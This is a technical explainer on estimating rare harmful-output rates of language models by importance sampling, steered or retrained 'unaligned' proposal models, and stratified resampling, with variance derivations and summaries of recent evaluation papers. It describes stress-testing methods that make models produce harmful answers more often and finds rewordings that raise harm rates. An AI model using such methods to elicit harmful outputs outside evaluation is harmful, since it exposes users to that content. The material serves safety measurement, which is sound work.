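# Stratified resampling in importance-weighted estimates of harmful-output rates

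## Estimating a rare harm rate from weighted samples

Importance sampling estimates how often an event happens under one probability distribution using samples from another. Safety evaluators use it to measure harmful language-model outputs that are too rare to count directly. They sample from an altered model that produces such outputs more often, and weight each output to correct for the alteration. Resampling turns a weighted sample into an unweighted one by copying some items and dropping others. It is a standard step in particle filters, which are algorithms for tracking something that cannot be observed directly. Stratified resampling spreads its random draws evenly over the total weight, and statisticians have proved that this limits the noise the draws add. How much this helps an evaluator depends on where in the evaluation the resampling happens.

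### The harm rate of a prompt

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and picks each token at random from a distribution that depends on the text so far. The same prompt can therefore produce different outputs on different occasions. Call the model under evaluation the target model, and write p(x) for the probability that it produces the output x in reply to one fixed prompt. A judge, which may be a classifier, another model or a person, marks each output harmful, h(x) = 1, or harmless, h(x) = 0. The harm rate μ is the probability that the target model's output to this prompt is harmful:

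μ = Σ p(x) h(x), with the sum running over all possible outputs.

The harmful-output rate can be above zero even when a model nearly always refuses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% produced at least one. For Phi-4, the shares were 1.0% and 27.1%.

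Such rates matter because language models are used so heavily. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that at this volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would still occur thousands of times a day.

μ is specific to one prompt, and small changes of wording can change it greatly. In tests by Angell and colleagues, the most harmful of 25 rewordings of one request raised Phi-4's estimated rate from about one in a million to 0.19. μ also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the true rate is 0.0001 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, the measured rate will be about 0.0011, eleven times the true rate, however good the sampling. The mathematics below defines an output as harmful if the judge flags it.

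### Why plain sampling fails

The obvious way to estimate μ is to draw N outputs from the target model and report the share that the judge marks harmful. Statisticians call this plain Monte Carlo. Each verdict is 0 or 1 with mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ), so the estimate has a standard error of √(μ(1 − μ)/N). What counts for a rare event is the error relative to μ:

relative standard error = √((1 − μ)/(Nμ)) ≈ 1/√(Nμ).

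The product Nμ is the expected number of harmful outputs in the sample. Harmless outputs add almost nothing to the precision. Owen (2018) calculates in *Monte Carlo* that a relative error of 10% requires about 100/μ samples. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, that is a million samples. Liu and colleagues give a million samples as the order of magnitude for a rate of 1 in 100,000, but a sample of that size would contain only about ten harmful outputs, giving a relative error of about 32%.

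With a small sample, the estimate is close to useless. If the true harm rate is μ = 0.0001, an evaluator who draws 500 outputs sees no harmful output in about 95% of attempts and reports zero. In the other 5%, the reported rate is at least 1/500, which is 20 times the true rate.

### Importance weights

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution q, the proposal, under which harmful outputs are common. In practice q usually belongs to an altered copy of the target model. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives the identity behind the method:

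μ = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x)

 = the average of w(x) h(x) over outputs from q, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. An output that the proposal produces 2,000 times as often as the target model gets a weight of 1/2,000. The evaluator draws N outputs from q and reports

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ wᵢhᵢ.

Every term in this sum has expected value μ, so the average does too, and the estimate is unbiased. This holds only if the proposal gives some probability to every harmful output that the target model can produce, since an output with q(x) = 0 drops out of the second sum. The proposal need not cover harmless outputs, because h(x) = 0 removes them anyway. Angell and colleagues state that q must cover everything the target model can write, which is sufficient but stricter than this estimate requires.

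An unbiased estimator is right on average over many runs, but it can still be wrong in almost every individual run. Suppose the harmful outputs fall into two kinds, each with probability 0.00005 under the target model, and the proposal produces the first kind in 20% of its samples and the second once in 10,000. With 500 samples, about 95% of runs contain no outputs of the second kind and give an estimate near 0.00005, half the true rate. Most of the remaining runs contain a single output of that kind, which has a weight of 0.5 and adds 0.001 to the estimate, ten times the true rate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage: the proposal produces some harmful outputs far too rarely for the probability they have under the target model.

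The variance formula makes the same point in general:

Var(μ̂) = (1/N) · (average of w²h under q − μ²).

The estimator's variance is zero for a proposal that produces only harmful outputs, in the same relative proportions as the target model does. Every weight then equals the harm rate μ, so one sample would give the exact rate. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, but it shows that a good proposal makes harmful outputs frequent and keeps their weights close to one another.

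### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Many statistical programs use a second version of the estimate, which divides by the total weight instead of by N:

μ̃ = Σ wᵢhᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The self-normalised estimator weights each output by its importance weight divided by the sum of all the weights in the sample. It is needed when p and q are known only up to a constant factor, because the constants cancel. It also makes the estimated rates of harmful and harmless outputs add up to one. However, it requires a proposal that covers harmless outputs as well as harmful ones, and it is slightly biased in finite samples.

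Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of draws, N, is usually the worse choice for small probabilities. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, compared the two methods on a problem with a known answer, the 1% chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326. Each trial used 40 draws from a normal distribution centred on that threshold. Over 2,000 trials, the mean squared error (in squared percentage points) was 0.068 when dividing by N and 4.14 when dividing by the total weight. Plain sampling would have had an error of 2.475. Dividing by the total weight increased the error because it made the estimate depend on the weights of draws below the threshold, which have no bearing on the event. When half the draws came from the original distribution, the two errors were almost the same, at 0.13 when dividing by N and 0.16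 when dividing by the total weight.

Owen shows that even the best proposal for the normalised estimator draws half its samples outside the rare event, and that the estimator's variance cannot approach zero. For a harm rate, the relative error is at least about 2/√N in large samples, or 9% with 500 outputs. An evaluator who can compute p(x) and q(x) exactly has little reason to accept this limit, so (1/N) Σ wᵢhᵢ is the natural default. The difference between the two estimators still matters for what follows, because resampling uses the normalised weights.

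### What resampling does in a particle filter

*Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation* (Gordon, Salmond and Smith, 1993) introduced the bootstrap filter. In one of the paper's test problems, a fixed observer tries to locate a moving target from noisy measurements of its direction alone. The filter keeps a large set of guesses about the target's position and velocity, now usually called particles. At each time step, it moves every particle forward according to a model of the target's motion, with random noise. When a measurement arrives, the filter gives each particle a weight proportional to how probable that measurement would be if the particle were correct. It then resamples the particles and goes on to the next step.

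To resample, the algorithm lays the normalised weights end to end along a line of length one. It picks a random point on the line, copies the particle whose segment contains the point, and repeats this N times. Each particle is copied N times its normalised weight on average, so in a set of ten, a particle with weight 0.3 gets three copies on average, while one with weight 0.01 usually disappears. All the copies then carry equal weight. Kitagawa developed a closely related filter at about the same time, and his 1996 paper replaced the independent points with one point in each of N equal slices of the line, a method called stratified resampling. *Computational aspects of sequential Monte Carlo filter and smoother* (Kitagawa, 2014) describes the method again and uses it for large simulations.

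Without resampling, a particle's weight is the product of its weights at all the steps so far, so small differences compound. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön, 2019) illustrates this with five particles over six steps, by the end of which one particle holds nearly all the weight. Any further computation on the other four would be wasted. Resampling drops most of the low-weight particles and makes several copies of the high-weight ones, so that the next round of simulation is more useful. The weight of a language-model output is also a product, with one ratio per token, and Yang and colleagues note that even modest differences at each token can build up into highly variable weights over a long output.

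Resampling immediately adds some error to the filter's estimate. The resampled set matches the weighted one only on average, and any one draw gives somewhat too many copies of some particles and too few of others. The extra variance from this draw, with the weighted sample held fixed, is the resampling variance. Kitagawa measured how far the filter's distribution was from the true one just before and just after resampling, in a simple model with Gaussian noise. Even with stratified draws, the error rose from 3.22 to 3.34 with 100 particles and from 0.539 to 0.550 with 1,000. These losses are small, and the filter can recover from them because random motion then moves copies of the same particle apart. Without this motion the copies stay identical, and Gordon and colleagues warned that the whole set may then rapidly collapse to a single value.

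### A worked example and three places to resample

In this example, a prompt has a harm rate of μ = 0.0001 under the target model, and an evaluator draws N = 500 outputs from a proposal. Angell and colleagues report estimating rates of this order with this many samples. The hit rate r, the share of the proposal's outputs that are harmful, is 0.2, a value chosen for illustration. Harmful outputs have probability 0.0001 under the target model and 0.2 under the proposal, so their average weight is μ/r = 0.0005. The average weight of harmless outputs is (1 − μ)/(1 − r), or about 1.25.

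| | Harmful outputs | Harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 100 | 400 |
| Average weight | 0.0005 | about 1.25 |
| Total weight | 0.05 | about 500 |

The estimate is 0.05/500 = 0.0001, as it should be. Its error depends on how much the harmful outputs' weights differ among themselves. If c is their standard deviation divided by their mean, the variance formula gives

relative standard error = √(((1 + c²)/r − 1)/N).

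This is 8.9% with identical weights (c = 0), 13% with c = 1, and 31% with c = 3. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million outputs to match the 8.9% precision.

Measured gains have been far smaller than the ideal case suggests. Angell and colleagues matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But their reference was 10,000 plain samples per request, which at μ = 0.0001 contain one harmful output on average. They acknowledge that the reference is less reliable for very low rates, so a much larger gain at those rates would have been hard to confirm.

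The table also shows how this sample differs from a particle filter's, in which a high weight marks a particle worth pursuing. The harmful outputs make up a fifth of this sample but only one ten-thousandth of its total weight.

An evaluator could resample at any of three points in this procedure. One is at the end, after all 500 outputs are finished and graded, where resampling would replace the weighted set with an equally weighted one. Another is just before grading. If the judge is a human expert or an expensive model, the evaluator may be able to have only some of the 500 graded, and could use resampling to choose which.

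Resampling could also happen during generation, which is closest to what a particle filter does. The evaluator would pause generation at set points, copy some partial outputs, drop others and let the copies continue separately. Liu and colleagues do this with text from the target model itself, without a proposal. The key quantity at each pause is the prefix value, their term for the probability that a partial output will end up harmful if the target model completes it. In all three places the draw adds resampling variance, so resampling is worthwhile only if it sufficiently reduces the number of verdicts needed or makes sufficiently better use of the text still to be generated.

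## Building a proposal and computing the weights

A good proposal produces harmful outputs often, and in roughly the same proportions as the target model does. Making a model more harmful usually raises the rate of harmful outputs but distorts their proportions.

### What sets the variance

The variance formula of the previous section was

Var(μ̂) = (1/N) · (average of w²h under q − μ²).

Write p_H(x) = p(x)/μ for the target model's distribution over harmful outputs alone, and q_H(x) = q(x)/r for the proposal's. A harmful output then has the weight

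w(x) = p(x)/q(x) = (μ/r) · p_H(x)/q_H(x).

Only a share r of the proposal's outputs is harmful, so the average of w²h is r · (μ/r)² times the average of (p_H/q_H)² over the proposal's harmful outputs. The ratio p_H/q_H has an average of one there, so its average square is one plus its variance. That variance is the chi-square divergence, χ². Substituting gives

Var(μ̂) = (μ²/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

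Yang and colleagues use this decomposition to design proposals. The term (1 − r)/r is the penalty for drawing harmless outputs, and χ²/r is the penalty for covering the harmful outputs unevenly. Both are zero for the ideal proposal described earlier. χ² is the square of c, the relative spread of the harmful outputs' weights in the worked example.

Suppose χ² is 100 in that example, with μ = 0.0001, r = 0.2 and N = 500. The two terms are 4 and 500, so the relative standard error is √(504/500), or about 100%. The corresponding total for plain sampling is (1 − μ)/μ = 9,999, so each sample from the proposal is worth about 20 plain samples. Even if every output from the proposal were harmful, the error would still be 45% with χ² at 100. Reducing χ² to 1 while keeping r at 0.2 would bring the error down to the 13% calculated earlier.

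### Early work on random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied importance sampling to a related problem in which the input is random. They estimated how often a random input would lead a small model to choose a particular next token, when the model always chose the most probable one. They drew the input tokens independently from eight simple distributions. To find the true probabilities, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, and they picked target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was then limited to 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) model calls, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these events even once.

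"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two proposals. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately, and it did better on the smaller models. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, which lets it exploit combinations of tokens, and it did better on the larger models. Both generally outperformed methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations without finding an example of the event, and those methods outperformed plain sampling.

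Dependence between tokens matters even more for outputs, because a language model's distribution for each token depends on all the text before it. A good proposal has to coordinate its changes to all these distributions. An altered copy of the target model does this automatically, so later methods use one.

### Steered proposals

Angell and colleagues make their proposals by activation steering. While the target model generates text, they shift its internal activations towards the behaviour under study by an adjustable amount. Stronger steering produces more harmful outputs, but it also moves the model further from the distribution the evaluator wants to measure. They move it back towards that distribution in two ways.

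The first is mixing, where the proposal draws each token from a mixture of the target model's distribution, with share α, and the steered model's, with share 1 − α. The ratio of target to proposal probability at each token then cannot exceed 1/α, so the proposal can produce any output the target model can. The bound is weak for a whole output because the per-token ratios multiply. With α = 0.1, the bound on the weight of a 150-token output is 10¹⁵⁰.

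Mixing whole outputs gives a much stronger bound. An evaluator can draw a share α of the outputs entirely from the target model and the rest from the proposal, and weight every output by p/(αp + (1 − α)q). No weight can exceed 1/α, and the variance cannot exceed μ/(αN), which is about 1/α times that of plain sampling. This is the defensive mixture from Hesterberg's 1995 paper. It limits the worst-case variance more than it improves precision. With α = 0.1, the largest possible weight is 10, which is still 20,000 times the average harmful weight in the worked example.

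The other refinement is to generate the opening tokens with the steered model, then switch to the target model for the rest of the output. After the switch, the proposal and the target model have the same next-token probabilities, so each later token contributes a factor of one to the weight, and only the opening can make the weights vary. This should work best when the opening of an answer largely determines whether the rest will be harmful.

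The evaluator must still choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. Angell and colleagues adapt the cross-entropy method, a standard technique in rare-event simulation. They generate k outputs under randomly chosen settings and have the judge mark them. They then give each candidate setting φ the score

−(1/k) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ) log q_φ(xᵢ),

where w is the target model's probability divided by that of the random settings, and they keep the setting with the lowest score. This favours proposals that give high probability to the harmful outputs the target model is most likely to produce. One batch is enough to compare all the settings, since a new setting requires only rescoring the same outputs.

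The setting with the lowest expected score is the one closest to the ideal proposal in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a proposal with hit rate r, this divergence is log(1/r) plus the divergence of q_H from p_H. It has the same two parts as the variance but penalises under-coverage much less. If the proposal makes some harmful outputs 1,000 times too rare, the KL divergence weights them by a factor of log 1,000, or about 7, while χ² weights them by about 1,000. A setting can therefore score well and still have a high variance.

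Angell and colleagues ran this selection on 10% of the prompts and used the winning proposal for all of them. With 500 samples per prompt, the selected proposal had a lower mean squared error than a range of fixed steering strengths for every model they tested. Selecting one proposal for all prompts takes less compute than selecting one for each, but r and χ² will differ from prompt to prompt, and an average over prompts can look good even if the proposal works badly for some of them.

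### What 500 samples can establish

Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 outputs per prompt from the proposal in some comparisons and 500 in others. The 10- to 20-fold saving they report is the size of their plain-sampling reference, 10,000, divided by these numbers. It shows that the two estimates broadly agreed, but it doesn't measure the variance of either.

If the reported 20-fold saving is taken at face value, 500 weighted samples are as good as 10,000 plain ones. At a harmful-output rate of 0.0001, 10,000 plain samples have a 37% chance of containing no harmful output, and the relative error is 100%, the same as in the example with χ² = 100. The reported saving is therefore compatible with quite uneven coverage, and at this rate the 500 weighted samples give the right order of magnitude at best.

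The reference has the same limit. If it contains exactly one harmful output in 10,000, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.0000025 to 0.00056, a 220-fold range. Angell and colleagues also left out prompts whose reference estimate was zero, which skews the comparison at the lowest rates. A prompt with a true rate of 0.00001 is included only if its reference contains a harmful output, which has a probability of about 10%. The reference estimate is then at least ten times too high, and an accurate importance-sampling estimate will look like an underestimate. The comparison is much more informative at higher rates such as 0.01, where the reference has a relative error of about 10%.

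Some published estimates are far too low to check with 10,000 plain samples. For one request, Phi-4's estimated harm rate is 5.0 × 10⁻¹², but even if none of the 10,000 samples were harmful, the true rate could be as high as about 0.0003. The estimate may be right, but a proposal that misses the most likely harmful answers would also produce a very low number.

A separate test with the rewordings mentioned earlier supports the method where rates are higher. Angell and colleagues drew 100 plain samples for each original request and for the rewording with the highest weighted estimate. On a subset of 100 requests, the share with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The rewordings chosen by weighted estimate were therefore more dangerous than the originals.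 Angell and colleagues also estimated rates of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and of made-up facts on 20 leading questions each. The advantage over plain sampling was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

The paper describes each of these estimates as a plain average, (1/N) Σ wᵢhᵢ, with no resampling. The GitHub user rangell released the accompanying code as *LMTailRisk*. Its documentation describes the estimators as sequential Monte Carlo and counts the samples as particles, but it mentions no resampling step. Sequential Monte Carlo without resampling is ordinary importance sampling, so the name alone is not evidence that the code resamples. The paper's results also don't show whether resampling would help.

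### Proposals with retrained parameters

If the batch contains no harmful outputs, the cross-entropy score is zero for every setting, so selecting a setting by this score requires a batch that contains some. When harmful outputs have a probability of one in a million or less, finding any is itself a rare-event problem. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with Iterative Unalignment, which trains a copy of the target model to serve as the proposal. Training changes the copy's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to text.

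The training objective has two parts, matching the two terms of the variance. The first is a surrogate, a smooth score that rises as the event becomes more likely and guides training even when no sample contains the event. The second is a penalty, summed over every token, for moving away from the target model's next-token distribution. The algorithm strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size (a measure of how evenly weight is spread) falls too low, and relaxes it when the effective sample size is high enough. The estimate uses a fresh set of outputs drawn after training.

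Most of their tests concern simple events, such as whether a given token appears in the first 50 tokens of a story, chosen because the true probability is easy to find. For an ordinary output from the target model, the reference calculation adds up the probability the model gave to the token at each step until the token first appears. The average of this sum over many outputs is the probability of the event. Every output contributes, including those in which the token never appears. With about a million outputs, the reference value for an event of probability 4 × 10⁻⁹ had a relative error of 0.74%. No comparable shortcut exists when a judge has to read the finished answer.

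The paper's standard of accuracy is that 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth. Meeting it for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, took about 1,100 samples from the trained proposal, compared with 92 million plain samples. The trained proposal reduced computing time about 950-fold, including the time spent on training. The reduction stayed above 800-fold at all the output lengths and accuracy levels plotted for these events.

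The picture changes for less extreme events. Yang and colleagues also tested combinations of three tokens in ten-token outputs, with these results:

| Event | Probability | Plain samples needed | Proposal samples needed | Saving in samples | Saving in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "people" in that order | 0.000103 | 28,999 | 256 | 113-fold | 0.42-fold |
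| "the", "was", "connect" in that order | 0.00000125 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090-fold | 35-fold |
| "the", "was", "village" in any order | 0.0000806 | 37,162 | 640 | 58-fold | 0.56-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 0.00000372 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 196-fold | 11-fold |

In the worked example, where the probability is near 0.0001, training a proposal took about twice as long as plain sampling would take to reach this standard of accuracy. Training took 213 seconds, enough time for GPT-2 Small to write about 46,000 plain ten-token outputs. An evaluator could reduce the training time per prompt by using one proposal for many prompts, as Angell and colleagues do, but would risk worse coverage on some of them. The fixed training time would also matter less with a stricter accuracy target.

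More samples were also needed when the tokens could appear in any order, because the proposal then had to cover more ways of producing the event. Harmful answers can vary far more, and the largest model tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters. An 800-fold saving on single tokens is therefore a poor guide to the saving on harmful answers from a large model.

Yang and colleagues also trained versions of their proposal that shift only the activations. On 50-token outputs, these versions lost more of their advantage as the accuracy requirement tightened. This is a reason to suspect steering leaves a larger χ² than retraining does, although Yang and colleagues did not test Angell and colleagues' own proposals.

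### Harmful outputs missing from the sample

The target model produces two kinds of harmful output equally often, but the under-covering proposal in the previous section almost never produces one of them. Its χ² is about 500, and its true relative error with 500 samples is 224%. But most runs contain only the other kind. If those outputs all have the same weight, the evaluator calculates a χ² of zero and a relative error of 9%, even though the estimated harm rate is half the true rate.

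The largest contributions to χ² come from harmful outputs that the proposal seldom produces, so a batch of its outputs tends to omit them. Yang and colleagues point out that estimates of χ² are least reliable where coverage is worst, and that a high effective sample size cannot rule out this problem. Drawing more samples from the same proposal helps only once there are enough to include the missing outputs.

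For this reason they use the KL divergence of the proposal from the target model as the training penalty, rather than χ². The KL divergence depends mainly on outputs that the proposal produces often, so a batch can measure it well. In their comparison, it led to much more even weights than a χ² penalty did. It discourages the proposal from concentrating on a few outputs, but it cannot recover a kind of harmful output that the surrogate ignores. A surrogate that is too broad wastes samples on harmless text, but for an evaluator this is safer than one so narrow that the proposal almost never samples some kinds of harmful output.

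Even a correct value of χ² does not fully describe the risk. In the worked example, the two proposals in the table below both have a hit rate of 0.2 and a χ² of about 100. Each undersamples one kind of harmful output, and weights are equal within each kind.

| | Neglected kind makes up half of the harm rate | Neglected kind makes up a tenth of the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its share of the proposal's harmful outputs | 1 in 400 | 1 in 10,000 |
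| Runs of 500 samples that contain none of it | 78% | 99% |
| Typical estimate in those runs (true rate 0.0001) | 0.00005 | 0.00009 |
| Amount that each such output adds to the estimate | 0.0002 | 0.001 |

The estimates from both proposals have a relative standard error of about 100%. With the proposal in the left column, the estimate is usually half the true rate. With the one in the right column, it is usually only 10% too low, but about once in 100 runs it is some ten times too high.

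Squared error can also make a proposal look good when it misses most of the event. An estimate of zero has a relative error of only 100%, while an estimate ten times too high has a relative error of 900%. In one test by Yang and colleagues, the event with the least accurate estimates, which were consistently too low, showed the largest improvement in mean squared error over plain sampling. They measure errors in orders of magnitude instead, so a tenfold underestimate counts as much as a tenfold overestimate.

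### Markov chains as an alternative

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use the target model itself instead of an altered one. They take one output, cut it at a random point and have the target model write a new ending. They then accept or reject the result with a probability that depends on a score φ(x) of the text. Repeating this produces a Markov chain, a sequence in which each output depends only on the one before. In the long run, the chain visits outputs in proportion to p(x)e^(−λφ(x)), where λ sets how strongly it favours extreme scores. They run chains at several values of λ, add some plain samples, and combine everything with a reweighting method from physics to recover probabilities under the target model.

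Because the target model generates the new endings, its probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule. The evaluator therefore needs only completions and can study a model through an ordinary API, provided the API can continue a partly written answer.

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on a small model trained on children's stories, estimating how often it writes text that is very hard to read. Using about 400 million generated tokens each, the chains reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling did. Doubling the length of the chains still changed some of the most extreme estimates considerably.

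Reading difficulty varies smoothly, so it can guide a chain step by step, but a harm verdict of 0 or 1 cannot. Dorman and colleagues advise using a smooth score that correlates with the rare property. Yang and colleagues tried this on five token events, with 38% more computing time than their own method used. The chains estimated 0.00060 for an event with probability 0.00062, and 0.0000074 for one with probability 0.0000115. They never reached the other three events, whose probabilities were all below 0.000002. Yang and colleagues did not tune the chains for each event, so better settings might have found more. But they warn that chains can pass the usual convergence test without reaching the event, so an evaluator who uses them can still miss harmful outputs.

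### Computing the weights in practice

The probability of a long output is usually too small for a computer to store as an ordinary number, so programs work with logarithms:

log w = Σ [log p(token | text so far) − log q(token | text so far)].

The sum runs over every token of the output, including the end-of-sequence token. The distribution q must be the one the evaluator actually sampled from, with all steering and mixing applied. Both models must score the same sequence of tokens. If a program saves the output as text and tokenizes it again later, the tokens may differ, and the program would then calculate the probability of a sequence that the proposal never generated.

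Many evaluators cannot do this calculation for a commercial model. Steering and retraining require access to the model's parameters, a limitation that Angell and colleagues acknowledge. An evaluator without that access might still use the same model with a different prompt as the proposal, if the interface provides the probability of any output under the original prompt. If it provides probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each step, the evaluator cannot compute some of the ratios and must use plain sampling or a method that needs only completions, such as Dorman and colleagues' chains.

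Truncated sampling causes a different error. Many systems discard unlikely tokens at each step, for example by keeping only the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A proposal that does this can never produce harmful outputs that contain a discarded token, so the estimate is too low on average. The evaluator can't correct this error by drawing more samples or detect it from the weights.

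Truncation also raises the probabilities of the tokens that remain, since they must add up to one. An evaluator who samples from the truncated proposal but scores with the untruncated probabilities will make q too small and the weights too large. If truncation keeps 98% of the probability at a typical step, the weight of a 150-token output will be about 21 times too large. The simplest remedy is to sample from the proposal without truncation. If the deployed target model truncates, p should include that truncation, and any output the deployed system cannot produce gets a weight of zero. p should also reflect the deployed model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, because a harm rate measured at one temperature does not apply at another.

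Rounding can also distort the weights, because evaluators often generate text with a fast program and calculate probabilities with another that may round differently. If one program's log-probabilities are consistently off by 0.01 per token, the weight of a 150-token output is wrong by a factor of about 4.5. Independent errors of the same size mostly cancel and change the weight by only about 12%. Yang and colleagues rescore each batch under both the proposal and the target model. Using one program for both scores can remove errors they share, but it does not correct a difference between the program that sampled the text and the one that scored it. An evaluator can measure that difference by using the unaltered target model as the proposal and taking q from the sampling program and p from the scoring program. If the programs agree, every weight will equal one.

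## Choosing a resampling scheme

Suppose an evaluator draws m copies from N samples, where m may be smaller than N and sample i has normalised weight Wᵢ. Under every standard resampling scheme, the expected number of copies of sample i is mWᵢ. The schemes differ in how much the actual number varies around mWᵢ, and therefore in their resampling variance.

The estimate is the share of the m resampled copies that are harmful. Its average over repeated draws is the self-normalised estimate μ̃ = Σ Wᵢhᵢ. An evaluator who prefers μ̂ can multiply the share by the original sample's average weight. A better resampling scheme adds less noise, but no scheme can correct an error already in the weighted sample.

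### The four standard schemes

Multinomial, stratified and systematic resampling all use the line of normalised weights described earlier, which runs from 0 to 1. They differ only in how they choose the m points on it:

- Multinomial resampling draws m independent points, each from anywhere on the line.
- Stratified resampling cuts the line into m equal slices and draws one independent point in each. Point k is (k − 1 + vₖ)/m, where each vₖ is a separate random number between 0 and 1.
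- Systematic resampling draws a single random number v and puts point k at (k − 1 + v)/m, so the points are evenly spaced.

Residual resampling has two steps:

1. Make ⌊mWᵢ⌋ copies of each sample, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Call the total number of these copies R.
2. Draw the remaining m − R copies by multinomial resampling, with probabilities proportional to the leftovers mWᵢ − ⌊mWᵢ⌋.

Douc, Cappé and Moulines (2005), in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*, note that the paper that introduced systematic resampling to particle filtering called it "stratified" sampling. Because the names are not always reliable, an evaluator using someone else's code should check whether it draws one random number (systematic) or m (stratified).

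The difference between the schemes is easiest to see when all N weights are equal and m = N, so that resampling has nothing to correct. Stratified, systematic and residual resampling all return the original set, but multinomial resampling misses each sample with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37% for large N. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, calculate that about 10.3 of 16 equally weighted samples survive on average. They also point out that the effective sample size does not measure this loss, because it depends only on the weights, which remain equal after resampling. If the original samples were independent, multinomial resampling nearly doubles the variance of the estimate.

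Chopin, Singh and colleagues (2022) report in *On resampling schemes for particle filters with weakly informative observations* that resampling schemes can perform very differently when the weights are nearly equal, but differ only slightly in experiments when the weights vary a lot.

### Why stratified and residual resampling never do worse than multinomial

Douc and colleagues proved that stratified and residual resampling never have more resampling variance than multinomial resampling, whatever the weights, the order of the samples or the function of the samples. One argument can cover both schemes, since both proofs use Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of several squared numbers is at least the square of their average.

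Let g(x) be any number attached to an output, such as the verdict h(x), and let G = Σ Wᵢg(xᵢ) be its weighted average. Each scheme makes m independent draws. Write pₖᵢ for the probability that draw k picks sample i. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Stratification and Optimal Resampling for Sequential Monte Carlo*, arrange these probabilities in a matrix with a row for each draw and a column for each sample. Every row adds up to 1, and column i adds up to mWᵢ, the expected number of copies of sample i. The rows depend on the scheme:

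- In multinomial resampling, every row is simply the list of normalised weights.
- In stratified resampling, row k gives each sample's share of slice k.
- In residual resampling, R of the rows pick a particular sample with certainty, and the others contain the leftover probabilities.

Let gₖ = Σᵢ pₖᵢg(xᵢ) be the expected value of draw k. The variance of that draw is Σᵢ pₖᵢg(xᵢ)² − gₖ². Since the draws are independent, the variance of their average is the sum of these variances divided by m²:

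Var = (1/m²) Σₖ [Σᵢ pₖᵢg(xᵢ)² − gₖ²]

 = (1/m) [Σᵢ Wᵢg(xᵢ)² − (1/m) Σₖ gₖ²].

The second line uses the column totals. Its first term, Σᵢ Wᵢg(xᵢ)², is the same for every scheme. In multinomial resampling every gₖ equals G, so the subtracted term is G². In the other two schemes the gₖ can differ, but their average is still G, so by Jensen's inequality their average square is at least G². Their variance is therefore no larger than that of multinomial resampling.

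The reduction is exactly 1/m times the variance of the slice averages gₖ. Stratified resampling therefore helps more when these averages differ more, and does not help when they are all equal.

Residual resampling has no advantage over multinomial resampling when every normalised weight is below 1/m, where m is the number of copies drawn. Its first step then makes no copies, and its second step is ordinary multinomial resampling. This can easily happen when an evaluator draws fewer copies than there are samples. In the worked example with 500 outputs, a typical harmless output has a normalised weight of about 0.0025, so if the evaluator draws 100 copies, the expected number of copies of that output is about 0.25. With weights this even, residual and multinomial resampling are the same, but stratified resampling can still reduce the variance.

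### The variance of a harm verdict

For a verdict of 0 or 1, the expected value of the draw from a slice is the harmful share of the weight in that slice, f. The draw has variance f(1 − f), so

stratified resampling variance = (1/m²) Σ f(1 − f), summed over the m slices.

A slice adds nothing to the variance if its weight is all harmful or all harmless, and adds the most, 1/(4m²), if half its weight is harmful. The total variance therefore depends on how many slices are mixed and how evenly. This makes the order of the samples matter, and sorting them by a suitable score minimises the variance.

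Li and colleagues illustrate the schemes with five samples that have weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, from which they draw m = 4 copies. Suppose the judge marks samples 2 and 5 harmful, so that the weighted harmful share is 0.4. In the given order, the slices are:

| Slice | Contents, as shares of the slice | f | f(1 − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sample 1 only | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 sample 1, 0.8 sample 2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
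| 3 | 0.4 sample 2, 0.4 sample 3, 0.2 sample 4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.6 sample 4, 0.4 sample 5 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

The last column adds up to 0.64, so the stratified variance is 0.64/16 = 0.04. The multinomial variance is 0.4 × 0.6/4 = 0.06.

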